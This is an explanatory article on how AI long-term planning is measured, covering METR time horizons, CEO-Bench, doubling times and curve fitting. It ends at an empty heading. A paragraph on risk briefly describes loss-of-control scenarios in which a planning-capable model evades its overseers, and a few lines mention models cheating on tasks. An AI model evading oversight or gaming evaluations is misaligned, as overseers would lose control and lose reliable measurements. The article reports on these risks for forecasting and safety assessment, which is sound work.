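# Long-term planning and strategy in AI systems: how the gap with people is measured and whether it is closing

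## What planning, strategy and the gap with people mean

Long-term planning means choosing actions now to get results much later. People do it when they train for a profession or run a company. Since the 1950s, artificial intelligence researchers have written programs that plan for narrow, precisely defined problems. A newer question is how well general-purpose large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, can plan. These models learn from enormous amounts of text and can attempt almost any task described in words.

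AI models have a mixed record on long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled engineer about twelve hours. But when *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) put sixteen models in charge of a simulated software company for 500 days, thirteen either went bankrupt or finished even their best run with less money than they started with. Whether models are catching up with people depends on what "planning", "long" and "gap" mean, and people use all three words loosely.

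### Agents and scaffolds

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Running a company requires taking actions, so developers turn the model into an agent, which is a language model that acts in steps, using tools and seeing the results. The tools may include a web browser, a terminal for running code, or a file for keeping notes. The scaffold, which some writers call a harness, is the software that gives the model its tools, its memory and a loop in which to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts, uses the terms in much the same way.

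A test score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Chen and colleagues used a minimal scaffold of their own for most of their runs. When they swapped it for Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, the same models took far fewer turns per simulated day and got worse results. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, treats as an open problem how much of the ability to finish such tasks comes from the model and how much from the software around it.

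### Making a plan, carrying it out and choosing a strategy

Suppose a baker who is about to open a shop draws up a supplier schedule. The oven takes eight weeks to arrive, so she must order it in January. Flour comes every Monday, and if stock falls below ten sacks, she orders extra. This schedule is a plan, which is a sequence or policy of actions chosen in advance because of where it should lead. The rule about ten sacks is the policy part because it fixes what to do in a situation that might not come up. Someone can check much of the plan on paper before the shop opens, for instance whether every delivery comes before the day she needs it and whether the money lasts until the first sales.

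Then she has to keep to the schedule for a year. This is execution, which means carrying out a plan step by step without losing track or making errors. No single Monday is difficult, but over the year she has to notice in July that a delivery was two sacks short, remember what she agreed with the dairy in March, and keep small slips from adding up. The survey by Chen and colleagues calls what she needs here "coherence", meaning that actions across many steps stay consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan for reaching it. Agents lose coherence by forgetting an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job done, or drifting away from the goal they were given.

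In September a rival opens across the street and sells bread at two thirds of her price. The schedule doesn't cover this. She could cut her own prices and hope that her savings outlast the rival's, put the savings into cakes that the rival can't make, or sell the shop while it is still worth something. The rival will probably react to whichever she picks. Her decision requires strategy, which means choosing goals and committing limited resources over time, under uncertainty or against others who respond.

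These abilities overlap. Rearranging the week after a missed delivery, for example, is planning done during execution. But the distinction is worth keeping because an agent can be good at one and bad at another, and a final score seldom shows which. If the shop closes after ten months, a tester who sees only the closing balance can't tell whether the schedule was wrong from the start, the baker stopped following a sound one in June, or she followed it throughout but lost her customers to the rival.

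### Three meanings of "long"

A task can be long because it takes many steps that depend on one another. The survey by Chen and colleagues defines a task's horizon roughly this way, as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions from start to completion. A task can also be long in clock time, because the agent runs for hours or weeks, or in human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete it.

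An agent that reads a thermometer once an hour for a month runs for a long time but makes almost no dependent decisions. Agents are also typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. This is partly because agents often write in one go what a person writes in several attempts. A task that takes a person eight hours may thus take an agent an hour or two. Human time works as a measure of difficulty, and the best-known measure of progress, METR's time horizon, is expressed in human time. It is the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate, as METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limits. Readers often mistake it for the length of time that an agent can work unattended.

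The word "serial" matters because work that many people could divide up and finish quickly does not count as a long task. If a model is given a thousand separate mathematics problems that would each take a person an hour, the total human labour is a thousand hours, but a thousand people could finish in one hour because no problem depends on another. METR treats this as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching a text of ten million words for a few sentences is similar, since people could split the text between them. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. For the baker, pricing a thousand kinds of biscuit one by one would be a lot of work but still a short task. Building a reputation with a particular group of customers is a long task, because what she can do in the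 tenth month depends on what she did in the second.

Context length and long-term memory are often confused with these lengths, but both describe the system rather than the task. Context length is the amount of text a model can attend to at once. Long-term memory is the system's ability to keep information from one step or session to the next. A model with a very long context may still retain nothing from one session to the next. An agent with a short context can still complete a long task if its scaffold keeps summarising what has happened, though the summaries may omit a detail that turns out to matter.

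### Ahead of whom?

A gap is a difference between two results, so somebody has to choose the second one. Researchers use four kinds of reference.

Skilled people are the most common choice, but the standard they set varies widely between studies. METR records the working times of professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity who have about five years of experience on average. They start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire would, so they probably take longer than someone who already knows it. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well models choose experiments in AI research, sets a higher standard. Its 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field first. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, and models are compared with the best human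 attempt at each task. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where agents build other AI agents for a simulated business user, the two people who attempted each task could use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. The agent did worse than the stronger of these two AI-assisted people on most tasks.

A second option is to compare AI systems with average people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks as the model with the same instructions and tools. This comparison works well for everyday abilities, but it is a strange standard for running a company because most adults have never done it.

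The third reference is a specialised program, built for only one kind of problem. Chess engines are a familiar example. Another is the classical planner, a search program that finds valid action sequences for formally described problems. When such a program is far better than any person, it gives an idea of how far performance can exceed the human level.

Finally, a rule-based baseline is a simple program that plays or manages by fixed, hand-written rules. For the bakery, the rules might be to never change prices and to reorder when stock falls below ten sacks. None of the models in CEO-Bench beat the baseline, although one would expect any intelligent manager to do so. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that holds prices fixed, concentrates advertising on a few groups of customers and adjusts capacity to recent usage. It ended with $15.8 million, against $12.6 million for the best run of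 the best model, Claude Fable 5. The researchers had tried many settings of the rules and reported the best one.

An invented example shows how much hangs on the choice. Suppose that a simulated bakery runs for a year and yields these profits:

| Who runs the bakery | Profit after one year |
|---|---|
| Specialised optimising program | £95,000 |
| Experienced shop managers (median) | £70,000 |
| Fixed rules | £52,000 |
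| The model | £45,000 |
| Average adults (median) | £20,000 |

Newspapers could correctly report both that AI runs a shop more than twice as profitably as people do and that it loses to a twenty-line program. If next year's model earns £60,000, it will beat the fixed rules but still earn £10,000 less than the managers. This is why *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that claims of "human-level" performance depend on the benchmark and on the sample of people behind it. Many tests of agents include no human result, and according to *AppSci-Bench*, comparisons with anything other than another AI system are rare.

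### What makes planning hard to test

A task is checkable if its success can be tested quickly and automatically. For example, a programmer who fixes a bug can run the program and see within seconds whether the fix worked. A baker deciding whether to sign a five-year lease faces a judgment task, because the success of that decision is slow or expensive to assess, or open to dispute. Much of what people mean by long-term planning is closer to a judgment task, and five features make a task more like one.

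The most obvious difficulty in long-term planning is delayed feedback. A bakery that buys better flour pays more today and may gain regular customers next spring. In CEO-Bench, the agent pays many costs immediately, but the effects on revenue and reputation appear weeks later. The delay is a problem for the tester as well as the agent, because a run of several hundred decisions may produce a single number at the end, without showing which decisions affected it.

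Hidden information makes this worse. Neither the baker nor the agent in CEO-Bench can look up what customers would be willing to pay. The agent has to work it out from sales, cancellations and complaints, or pay for market research. A good test of this kind shows whether an agent looks for information it lacks.

Some choices are also irreversible. A coding agent can usually undo an edit and try again, but in CEO-Bench the run ends as soon as cash falls below zero, so an agent cannot go bankrupt and then use what it learned to try again.

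The world may also change while a plan is under way. Customers' tastes drift and the economy turns, so a price that was right in January can be wrong by autumn. CEO-Bench simulates all of these changes, yet the program with fixed prices still beat every model. A high score in a changing simulated world therefore doesn't necessarily reflect skill at adapting.

Opponents are a special case of a changing world because they change in response to what the agent does. This is most pronounced in games against other players, but it also happens in CEO-Bench. Whenever the agent there improves its product, a simulated competitor raises customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of the agent's total improvement so far. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor, the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model they tried.

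All five features make results noisy, and averaging out the noise takes repeated runs, which are expensive. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run of CEO-Bench with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Three runs are too few to tell whether the $11.3 million came from a sound strategy or from luck, and the successful run alone cost about $153 in model fees.

A task that takes people a long time does not necessarily involve rivals or slow feedback. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. This makes measurement cleaner, but it also means that a model can score well on very long tasks of this sort without being tested against a rival or on decisions whose errors only show up months later.

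### Why forecasters and risk assessors care

Forecasters use the length of task that models can complete to estimate when AI might take over whole projects, including AI research itself. These estimates can change quickly. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the best model would reach tasks that take people 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a model had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast looked "much too conservative". The estimates can also depend heavily on a single assumption. In one forecasting model that METR describes, changing how quickly the growth in task length speeds up can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. Better data may be slow to come, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the relevant abilities were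 becoming harder to measure as well as improving rapidly.

People who assess the risks of autonomous systems worry about loss of control, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. It lists autonomous action and planning among the abilities that bear on this risk. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the scenarios researchers have proposed and finds that they include long-term planning, alongside deception and programming, as an ability that could help a model with bad aims evade its overseers. An agent that reliably executes other people's plans for weeks is mainly dangerous if people misuse it. Loss of control is more of a concern with an agent that can choose its own strategy against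 people trying to stop it, and the relevant measure is how its strategic skill compares with theirs.

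## Measuring the length of task a model can finish

Scores on ordinary benchmarks are difficult to compare. Google's Gemini 3.1 got 44.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Models had already run out of room to improve on MMLU, an older and easier exam. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that nobody can say how much harder the newer exam is, so the two sets of scores can't be combined to measure how much models have improved.

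METR avoids this problem by placing every task on one scale, the time a person takes to complete it. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers behind the method, starts with a typical result, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR begins with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are single computer operations that take a person a few seconds, and the longer ones can take a full working day. One task, speeding up a Python program with a graphics processor, takes a specialist about eight hours, according to a review of the original study on the programmer's blog emptysqua.re. Each task comes with written instructions, a place to submit the answer and a program that scores it.

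Next, METR pays skilled contractors to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the models get. Each task typically gets about four human attempts (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR keeps the successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times. Suppose three contractors finish a task in one, two and four hours, and a fourth runs out of time after eight. The geometric mean is the cube root of the three successful times multiplied together, which is two hours. An ordinary average would be two hours and twenty minutes, because it gives more weight to the slowest time.

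The fourth contractor's failed attempt has no effect on the result. If METR counted failed attempts in some way, the task would look longer, which would raise the time horizon of any model that solved it. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. In this respect METR's method makes models look weaker than they are. A model's failures always count against it, even though a model that succeeds half the time on a task that defeats half of the contractors is doing about as well as they are.

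Some tasks have no usable human times, for instance because too few people succeeded. METR instead used an expert's estimate of the time for 29% of the tasks in the suite it introduced in January 2026.

To test a model, METR first tries it on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold that suits it and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. It then runs the model six times on every task in a separate, larger set, for a total of roughly a thousand runs, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Software and human reviewers look for cheating, and METR rescores runs where necessary. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model.

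The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. For each model, METR uses the formula

logit *p* = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

where *p* is the probability that the model completes a task, *t* is the task's human time, and logit *p* is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The number *a* moves the whole curve up or down, so abler models tend to have a higher *a*. The number *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from five minutes to ten lowers the logit by exactly as much as going from five hours to ten. This is an assumption, and Nguyen and Fithian find that it fits badly between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for models.

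The 228 tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks, and METR gives tasks from large families less weight so that near-duplicates don't dominate the fit. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which *p* equals 0.5 on the fitted curve, and the 80% time horizon is the time at which *p* equals 0.8.

### The arithmetic for one model

GPT-5, which METR measured in August 2025, is far behind today's models, but its results make a convenient example. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's results as task lengths of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points are enough to recover the curve relating success rate to task length.

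At 50% the odds are one to one, so the logit is zero. This means that *a* equals *b* × log₂(137), or 7.098*b*. At 80% the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The base-2 logarithm of 25 is 4.644, so:

7.098*b* − 4.644*b* = 1.386

This gives *b* ≈ 0.565 and *a* ≈ 4.01. An eight-hour task takes a person 480 minutes, and the base-2 logarithm of 480 is 8.907. The task's logit is therefore 4.01 − 0.565 × 8.907, or about −1.02, which is a probability of 26%.

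Each doubling of the time a person needs for a task multiplied GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57, so GPT-5 still had a reasonable chance of finishing a task three and a half times as long as its horizon. The same slow decline means that it was reliable only on very short tasks. Extending the curve to a 99% success rate gives tasks that take a person about half a minute.

METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a handful of broken ones could change the answer. The 80% horizon also deserves some caution, because it comes from the same two numbers, *a* and *b*, as the 50% horizon. If a new model solves a few more very long tasks but performs the same on short ones, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which METR notes can lower the model's 80% horizon. For someone who wants to hand over half-hour tasks and have them done reliably,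 the model's actual success rate on tasks of about that length is better evidence than the curve.

### Longer suites for stronger models

The first suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says most of the tasks behind its calculations took contractors eight hours or less. Those tasks were sufficient when the best models had horizons of about an hour, but soon few of them could distinguish between strong models. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the suite, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for the leading models, so getting one or two more of them right could raise a horizon significantly. Most were machine-learning tasks or cybersecurity puzzles that involve finding a hidden piece of text. The essay argues that AI companies train their models on these kinds of work, which would make the results a poor guide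 to performance on other work.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose to 31. These tasks matter most for measuring the strongest models, but they had the least human evidence behind them. METR had timed people on only 5, and the other 26 had estimated times.

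Changing the task suite changed METR's estimates. The table gives its 50% horizons, in minutes, for five models on both suites, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | First suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
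| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose 55% when it changed its task suite, although the model was the same. METR had also moved to different testing software, but it attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Because a horizon depends on the suite used to measure it, anyone comparing two models should check that both were measured on the same one.

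METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and runs at random from its data and refitting the curve. The intervals show how much the result might change if METR had picked other tasks of the same kind. The calculation assumes the human times are exact, and ErnestScribbler found that including their uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. A consistent bias in the human times would have a larger effect. If METR's contractors as a group were faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual contractors differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

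By February 2026 the new suite was running out of difficult tasks too. METR first put Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, with an interval of roughly 6 to 98 hours. In early March it corrected a mistake in its statistical fit, and two days later Cotra, who works at METR, put the estimate at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end of that interval would make Opus 4.6 level with the point estimate for Opus 4.5, while the high end would mean it could complete half of the tasks that take a person more than a week and a half of full-time work.

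An interval gets this wide when a model solves nearly all the tasks. To find the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Without enough failures, the estimate depends on a few very long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. In February, the same fit gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 and a half hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. The ratio between the two was about 14, compared with 5.5 for GPT-5. It is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from Opus 4.6 itself and how much comes from fitting a two-parameter curve to a suite of tasks it had nearly all solved.

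When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with version 1.1. A month later, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks.

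Some of those came on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on coverage by The Information, reports that the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives no confidence interval. A working week is about forty hours, well above the level at which version 1.1 stopped being reliable, so this result depends on the new tasks. GPT-5's result changed considerably between the first two suites, so part of the increase from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to GPT-6 Astra's week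 may also come from the change in tasks rather than from better models.

### Common misreadings

A 40-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the model runs, and a model that reaches it can't necessarily replace an employee for a week. METR's contractors are new to each project, whereas most of an employee's value may lie in what she already knows. If a company's billing program starts charging some customers twice, the engineer who wrote it might find the cause in half an hour, while a contractor might need four hours, mostly to learn how the program works. A model with a four-hour horizon would have even odds of fixing the fault, and if it succeeded, it would save the company half an hour of the engineer's time.

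The number also can't be converted into a share of jobs. In most jobs people have to deal with colleagues and customers, and often no program could check whether they did well. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research work.

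A model with a long time horizon may still be unable to run long software projects. METR judged in June that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research and development on leading projects lasting several weeks, although METR had been unable to find the model's limit with its hardest tasks.

### How much of this is planning?

The time a person takes to finish a task reflects more than the planning it requires. A task may take ten hours because every step depends on the one before, which does call for planning. But the time may also go to reading thousands of lines of unfamiliar code, learning how a graphics processor handles memory, or trying one idea after another until something works, none of which involves much planning.

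Human time is a good guide to how difficult a task is for models. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's original 170 tasks using only which models solved which tasks, then compared these estimates with the human times. The logarithm of human time rose in a nearly straight line with difficulty, and the line accounted for 81% of the variation. This is a strong relationship, but the tasks range from seconds to many hours, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would do fairly well over such a wide range. The relationship also doesn't explain what makes the long tasks hard.

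One of METR's own figures suggests that task length only partly explains why models fail. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had failed by losing track at random partway through, with the same chance on each task, the six runs of a task would be like six coin tosses, and all six would succeed on only about one task in 64. The actual pattern fits better with a model that has the knowledge and skills for some tasks but lacks them for others of the same length. A model that makes the same planning mistake every time could also fail all six runs, so the horizon alone doesn't show whether the cause is a bad plan or missing knowledge.

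The suite also leaves out much of what makes planning difficult for people. For the original study, METR's researchers listed 16 features that make a task "messy". According to emptysqua.re, these include mistakes that can't be undone, resources that each attempt uses up, and uncertainty about whether one's own actions caused what happened. The baker faces similar conditions when she decides whether to sign a lease. Messiness hurts models more than people, although models have improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. METR chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so even its messier tasks are probably tidy compared with running a business.

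METR's test of Mythos 5 shows that a model can have a very long horizon and still make poor decisions about direction. The model did very well on the hard software tasks, though it sometimes misread nuanced instructions. On a separate research task with a more open-ended goal, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

A model's success on these tasks is more informative than its failure, which may come from a gap in knowledge that has no bearing on planning. METR excludes tasks that people could easily split into independent parts, so a model that completes a task that takes a person ten hours must have kept a large piece of work coherent, either by planning ahead or by noticing and repairing its errors along the way. This is good evidence of execution but weaker evidence that the model planned in advance, because programmers can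 often succeed by trying something, running the tests and trying again. It is hardly any evidence of strategy, since the tasks supply the goal and no other party responds to what the model does.

### Horizons outside software

*The "Length" of "Horizons"*, an essay on the measure, describes METR's hope that it could be an "omnibenchmark", expressing the performance of roughly any model on roughly any task in the same units. Almost every kind of work can be measured by how long it takes a person, but a single horizon may not represent a model's performance across all of them.

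In July 2025 METR looked at nine benchmarks covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. Horizons grew at generally similar rates in these fields and in software, but their absolute lengths differed. METR expects that horizons across all economically valuable tasks would range over several orders of magnitude. For a model with a ten-hour horizon in software, a horizon two orders of magnitude shorter would be six minutes. The software figure is therefore no basis for guessing how long a task the same model can handle in, say, operating a robot, and a decision about any field needs a horizon measured on tasks in that field.

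Such horizons are hard to measure because most benchmarks don't record how long people take, and timing experts is expensive. Liu and colleagues criticise METR's cross-domain work for relying on benchmark-specific rules of thumb and strong assumptions about the tasks. They instead use METR's tasks to fit a line relating difficulty to human time. They then estimate the difficulty of another benchmark's tasks from models' successes and failures, and use the line to estimate how long people would take.

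They applied this to four other benchmarks, including GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. They report that the predictions agree well with human times on the benchmarks that have some, such as one of real software faults, but these are again mostly programming and cybersecurity. Using the same line to estimate human times for office work assumes that an hour of office work is as hard for a model as an hour of programming. METR's finding that horizons differ so much between fields suggests that it often isn't.

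## Deciding whether progress is exponential

METR is best known for a chart that plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the horizon by the same factor, and the points lie close to a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian recall that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

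Many people say "exponential" when they just mean "fast". The claim behind the chart is more exact. It holds that the time horizon of the best models multiplies by a constant factor per unit of time:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* is the time since then and *d* is the doubling time. Exponential growth can be slow. Savings at 2% interest, for example, take 35 years to double. The questions are therefore how long *d* is and whether it has stayed the same.

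### Successive estimates of the doubling time

METR has estimated the doubling time for several periods and on several task suites. The table converts each estimate into growth per year.

| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time (interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | First | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | First | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 times |
| From 2023 | Version 1.1 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
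| From 2024 | First | 109 days | 10 times |
| From 2024 | Version 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | Enlarged again | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The first five rows come from METR's release of version 1.1, which gives no intervals for the period from 2024 onward. The last row comes from Faisal's account of the update by Kinniment and colleagues. METR rounds 196 days to seven months, and a doubling time of exactly seven months would give a yearly factor of 3.3.

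The doubling time in the table falls from 196 days to 131 and then to about 110, but about half of the first drop comes from a change of tasks. On the first suite, leaving out models from before 2023 shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 165. Moving to version 1.1 for the same years shortens it to 131. METR's estimates on the new suite are lower for GPT-4 and higher for recent models, which makes the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so show a slightly different trend.

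The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies inside the interval around the 131-day estimate and is longer than the 89 days METR found for models since 2024. It shows that fast growth has continued, but it isn't evidence that growth has sped up.

Errors in the human times affect the estimated growth rate less than they affect any single horizon, because a consistent bias moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR's most skilled contractors worked on the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

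### Which curve fits

METR's original study reports that an exponential curve fitted its data on models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. A linear trend adds the same amount every month. In a hyperbolic trend, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling took eight months, the next would take four, then two, and the curve would reach infinity after sixteen months.

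A rough calculation shows why the linear trend does so badly. Understanding AI gives GPT-2, from early 2019, a time horizon of about two seconds and GPT-5, from August 2025, one of about three hours. A straight line between these points rises by a little over two minutes a month and gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a horizon of nearly two hours. METR measured the first version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes on one of its task suites and 5.4 minutes on the other. An exponential through the same two points doubles every 6.3 months and gives GPT-4 about seven minutes, which is somewhat too high but far closer.

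The case against an upward-bending curve is weaker than the case against a straight one. METR's comparison stopped in March 2025, and the doubling times for recent years are shorter than the long-run figure. When METR joined its new estimates to the old ones for the earliest models, the points fit a line slightly less well. Either a gradual acceleration or a single increase in the growth rate around 2024, with steady growth before and after, could produce this. Jonas Moss argued in the title of a February 2026 post, which Nguyen and Fithian cite, that METR's data "can't distinguish between trajectories".

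A fourth candidate is the logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling:

*H*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

*L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the speed and *m* is the moment when the curve reaches half the ceiling. Well before *m*, the 1 in the denominator is tiny next to the other term, and the formula reduces to *L*e^(−*km*) × e^(*kt*), an ordinary exponential. Early data can therefore determine *k* and the product *L*e^(−*km*), but they can't separate *L* from *m*. For example, doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by one doubling time leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged.

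Suppose the best horizon today is 40 hours and growth follows a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling. With a ceiling of 4,000 hours (two years of work), the curve would now be 1% below a pure exponential. With a ceiling of 400 hours (ten weeks of work), it would be 10% below. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to detect either shortfall. METR rejects the logistic curve because it has seen no sign that growth is slowing, and it warns that small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons not to estimate a ceiling from the chart, but they don't show that there isn't one.

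### From a working week to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 4.2 times a 40-hour horizon, or 2.06 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, reaching it takes a little over seven months, until about July 2027. At seven months per doubling, it takes just over fourteen months, until early 2028.

The dates predicted by the two rates grow further apart for more distant targets. A working year of 2,000 hours is 5.6 doublings from 40 hours, which takes 20 months at the faster rate and nearly 40 at the slower one. An error in the starting point shifts every date by the same amount. If the true horizon today is 20 hours rather than 40, each target arrives one doubling later, which is 3.6 months at the faster rate and 7 at the slower one. An error of this size matters roughly as much as the choice of rate for the working month, but much less for the working year.

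### Are equal multiples equal gains?

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold. METR's formula also treats each tenfold increase in task length as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian first replaced METR's straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can be steep in one stretch and flat in another. They required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer, and they used the same curve for every AI model. METR had earlier tried splines without improving on straight lines. Nguyen and Fithian attribute this to METR fitting a separate spline to each AI model.

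They then built a fuller version using item-response theory, a set of methods from exam design. An exam designer who knows only which candidates answered which questions correctly can estimate the candidates' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. A question that only strong candidates answer must be hard, and a candidate who answers hard questions must be strong. Here the candidates are AI models and the questions are tasks. The chance of success depends on the difference between one number for the model's ability and one for the task's difficulty:

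logit *p* = *α* − *βθ*

In this formula, *α* is the model's ability, *θ* is the task's difficulty, and *β* is a scaling factor common to all models. The difficulty has three parts: one that the spline predicts from human time, one shared by a family of similar tasks, and one specific to the individual task. Two tasks of the same length can therefore differ in difficulty, which METR's formula doesn't allow for.

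The fuller version also accounts for how often repeated runs agree. If runs were independent, as METR's straight-line fit assumes, about 60% of sets of runs by one model on one task would be all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%, so six runs of the same task provide much less information than runs of six different tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian compared the approaches by splitting the 79 task families into five groups, fitting each approach on four groups and predicting the results on the fifth. Both of their versions were more accurate than the straight line on all twelve measures. For most individual AI models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and much of the overall improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

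The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a model can extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon look far apart on METR's chart, but their success rates are close at every task length. For the strongest models, the choice of curve hardly matters.

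Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, which they describe as an empirical observation, and their fits do not use release dates. When they ignored how long tasks take people and plotted each model's rescaled ability, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. It matched METR's horizons more closely than their own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of software ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

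On this reading, when a model's time horizon, measured in human time, grows exponentially, its ability rises linearly, and each equal rise in ability multiplies its odds of success by the same factor. With the slope of GPT-5's curve in the last section, a tenfold longer horizon multiplies the odds on any given task by about 6.5. A year of tenfold growth would therefore raise a 10% success rate on a task to about 42%, and a 50% success rate to about 87%. These gains are large, but they don't make the model ten times as capable in any ordinary sense.

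The flat stretch also matters for interpreting the newest results. Nguyen and Fithian's data end at tasks of about 30 hours, and they see no reason why the straight line must continue for longer tasks. If difficulty hardly rises between 20 and 60 hours, a small gain in ability could take a model from 20-hour tasks to 60-hour ones, which would look like a leap on the chart. If difficulty rises steeply, progress would seem to stall on the chart while models were still improving.

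### Objections to the chart's scale

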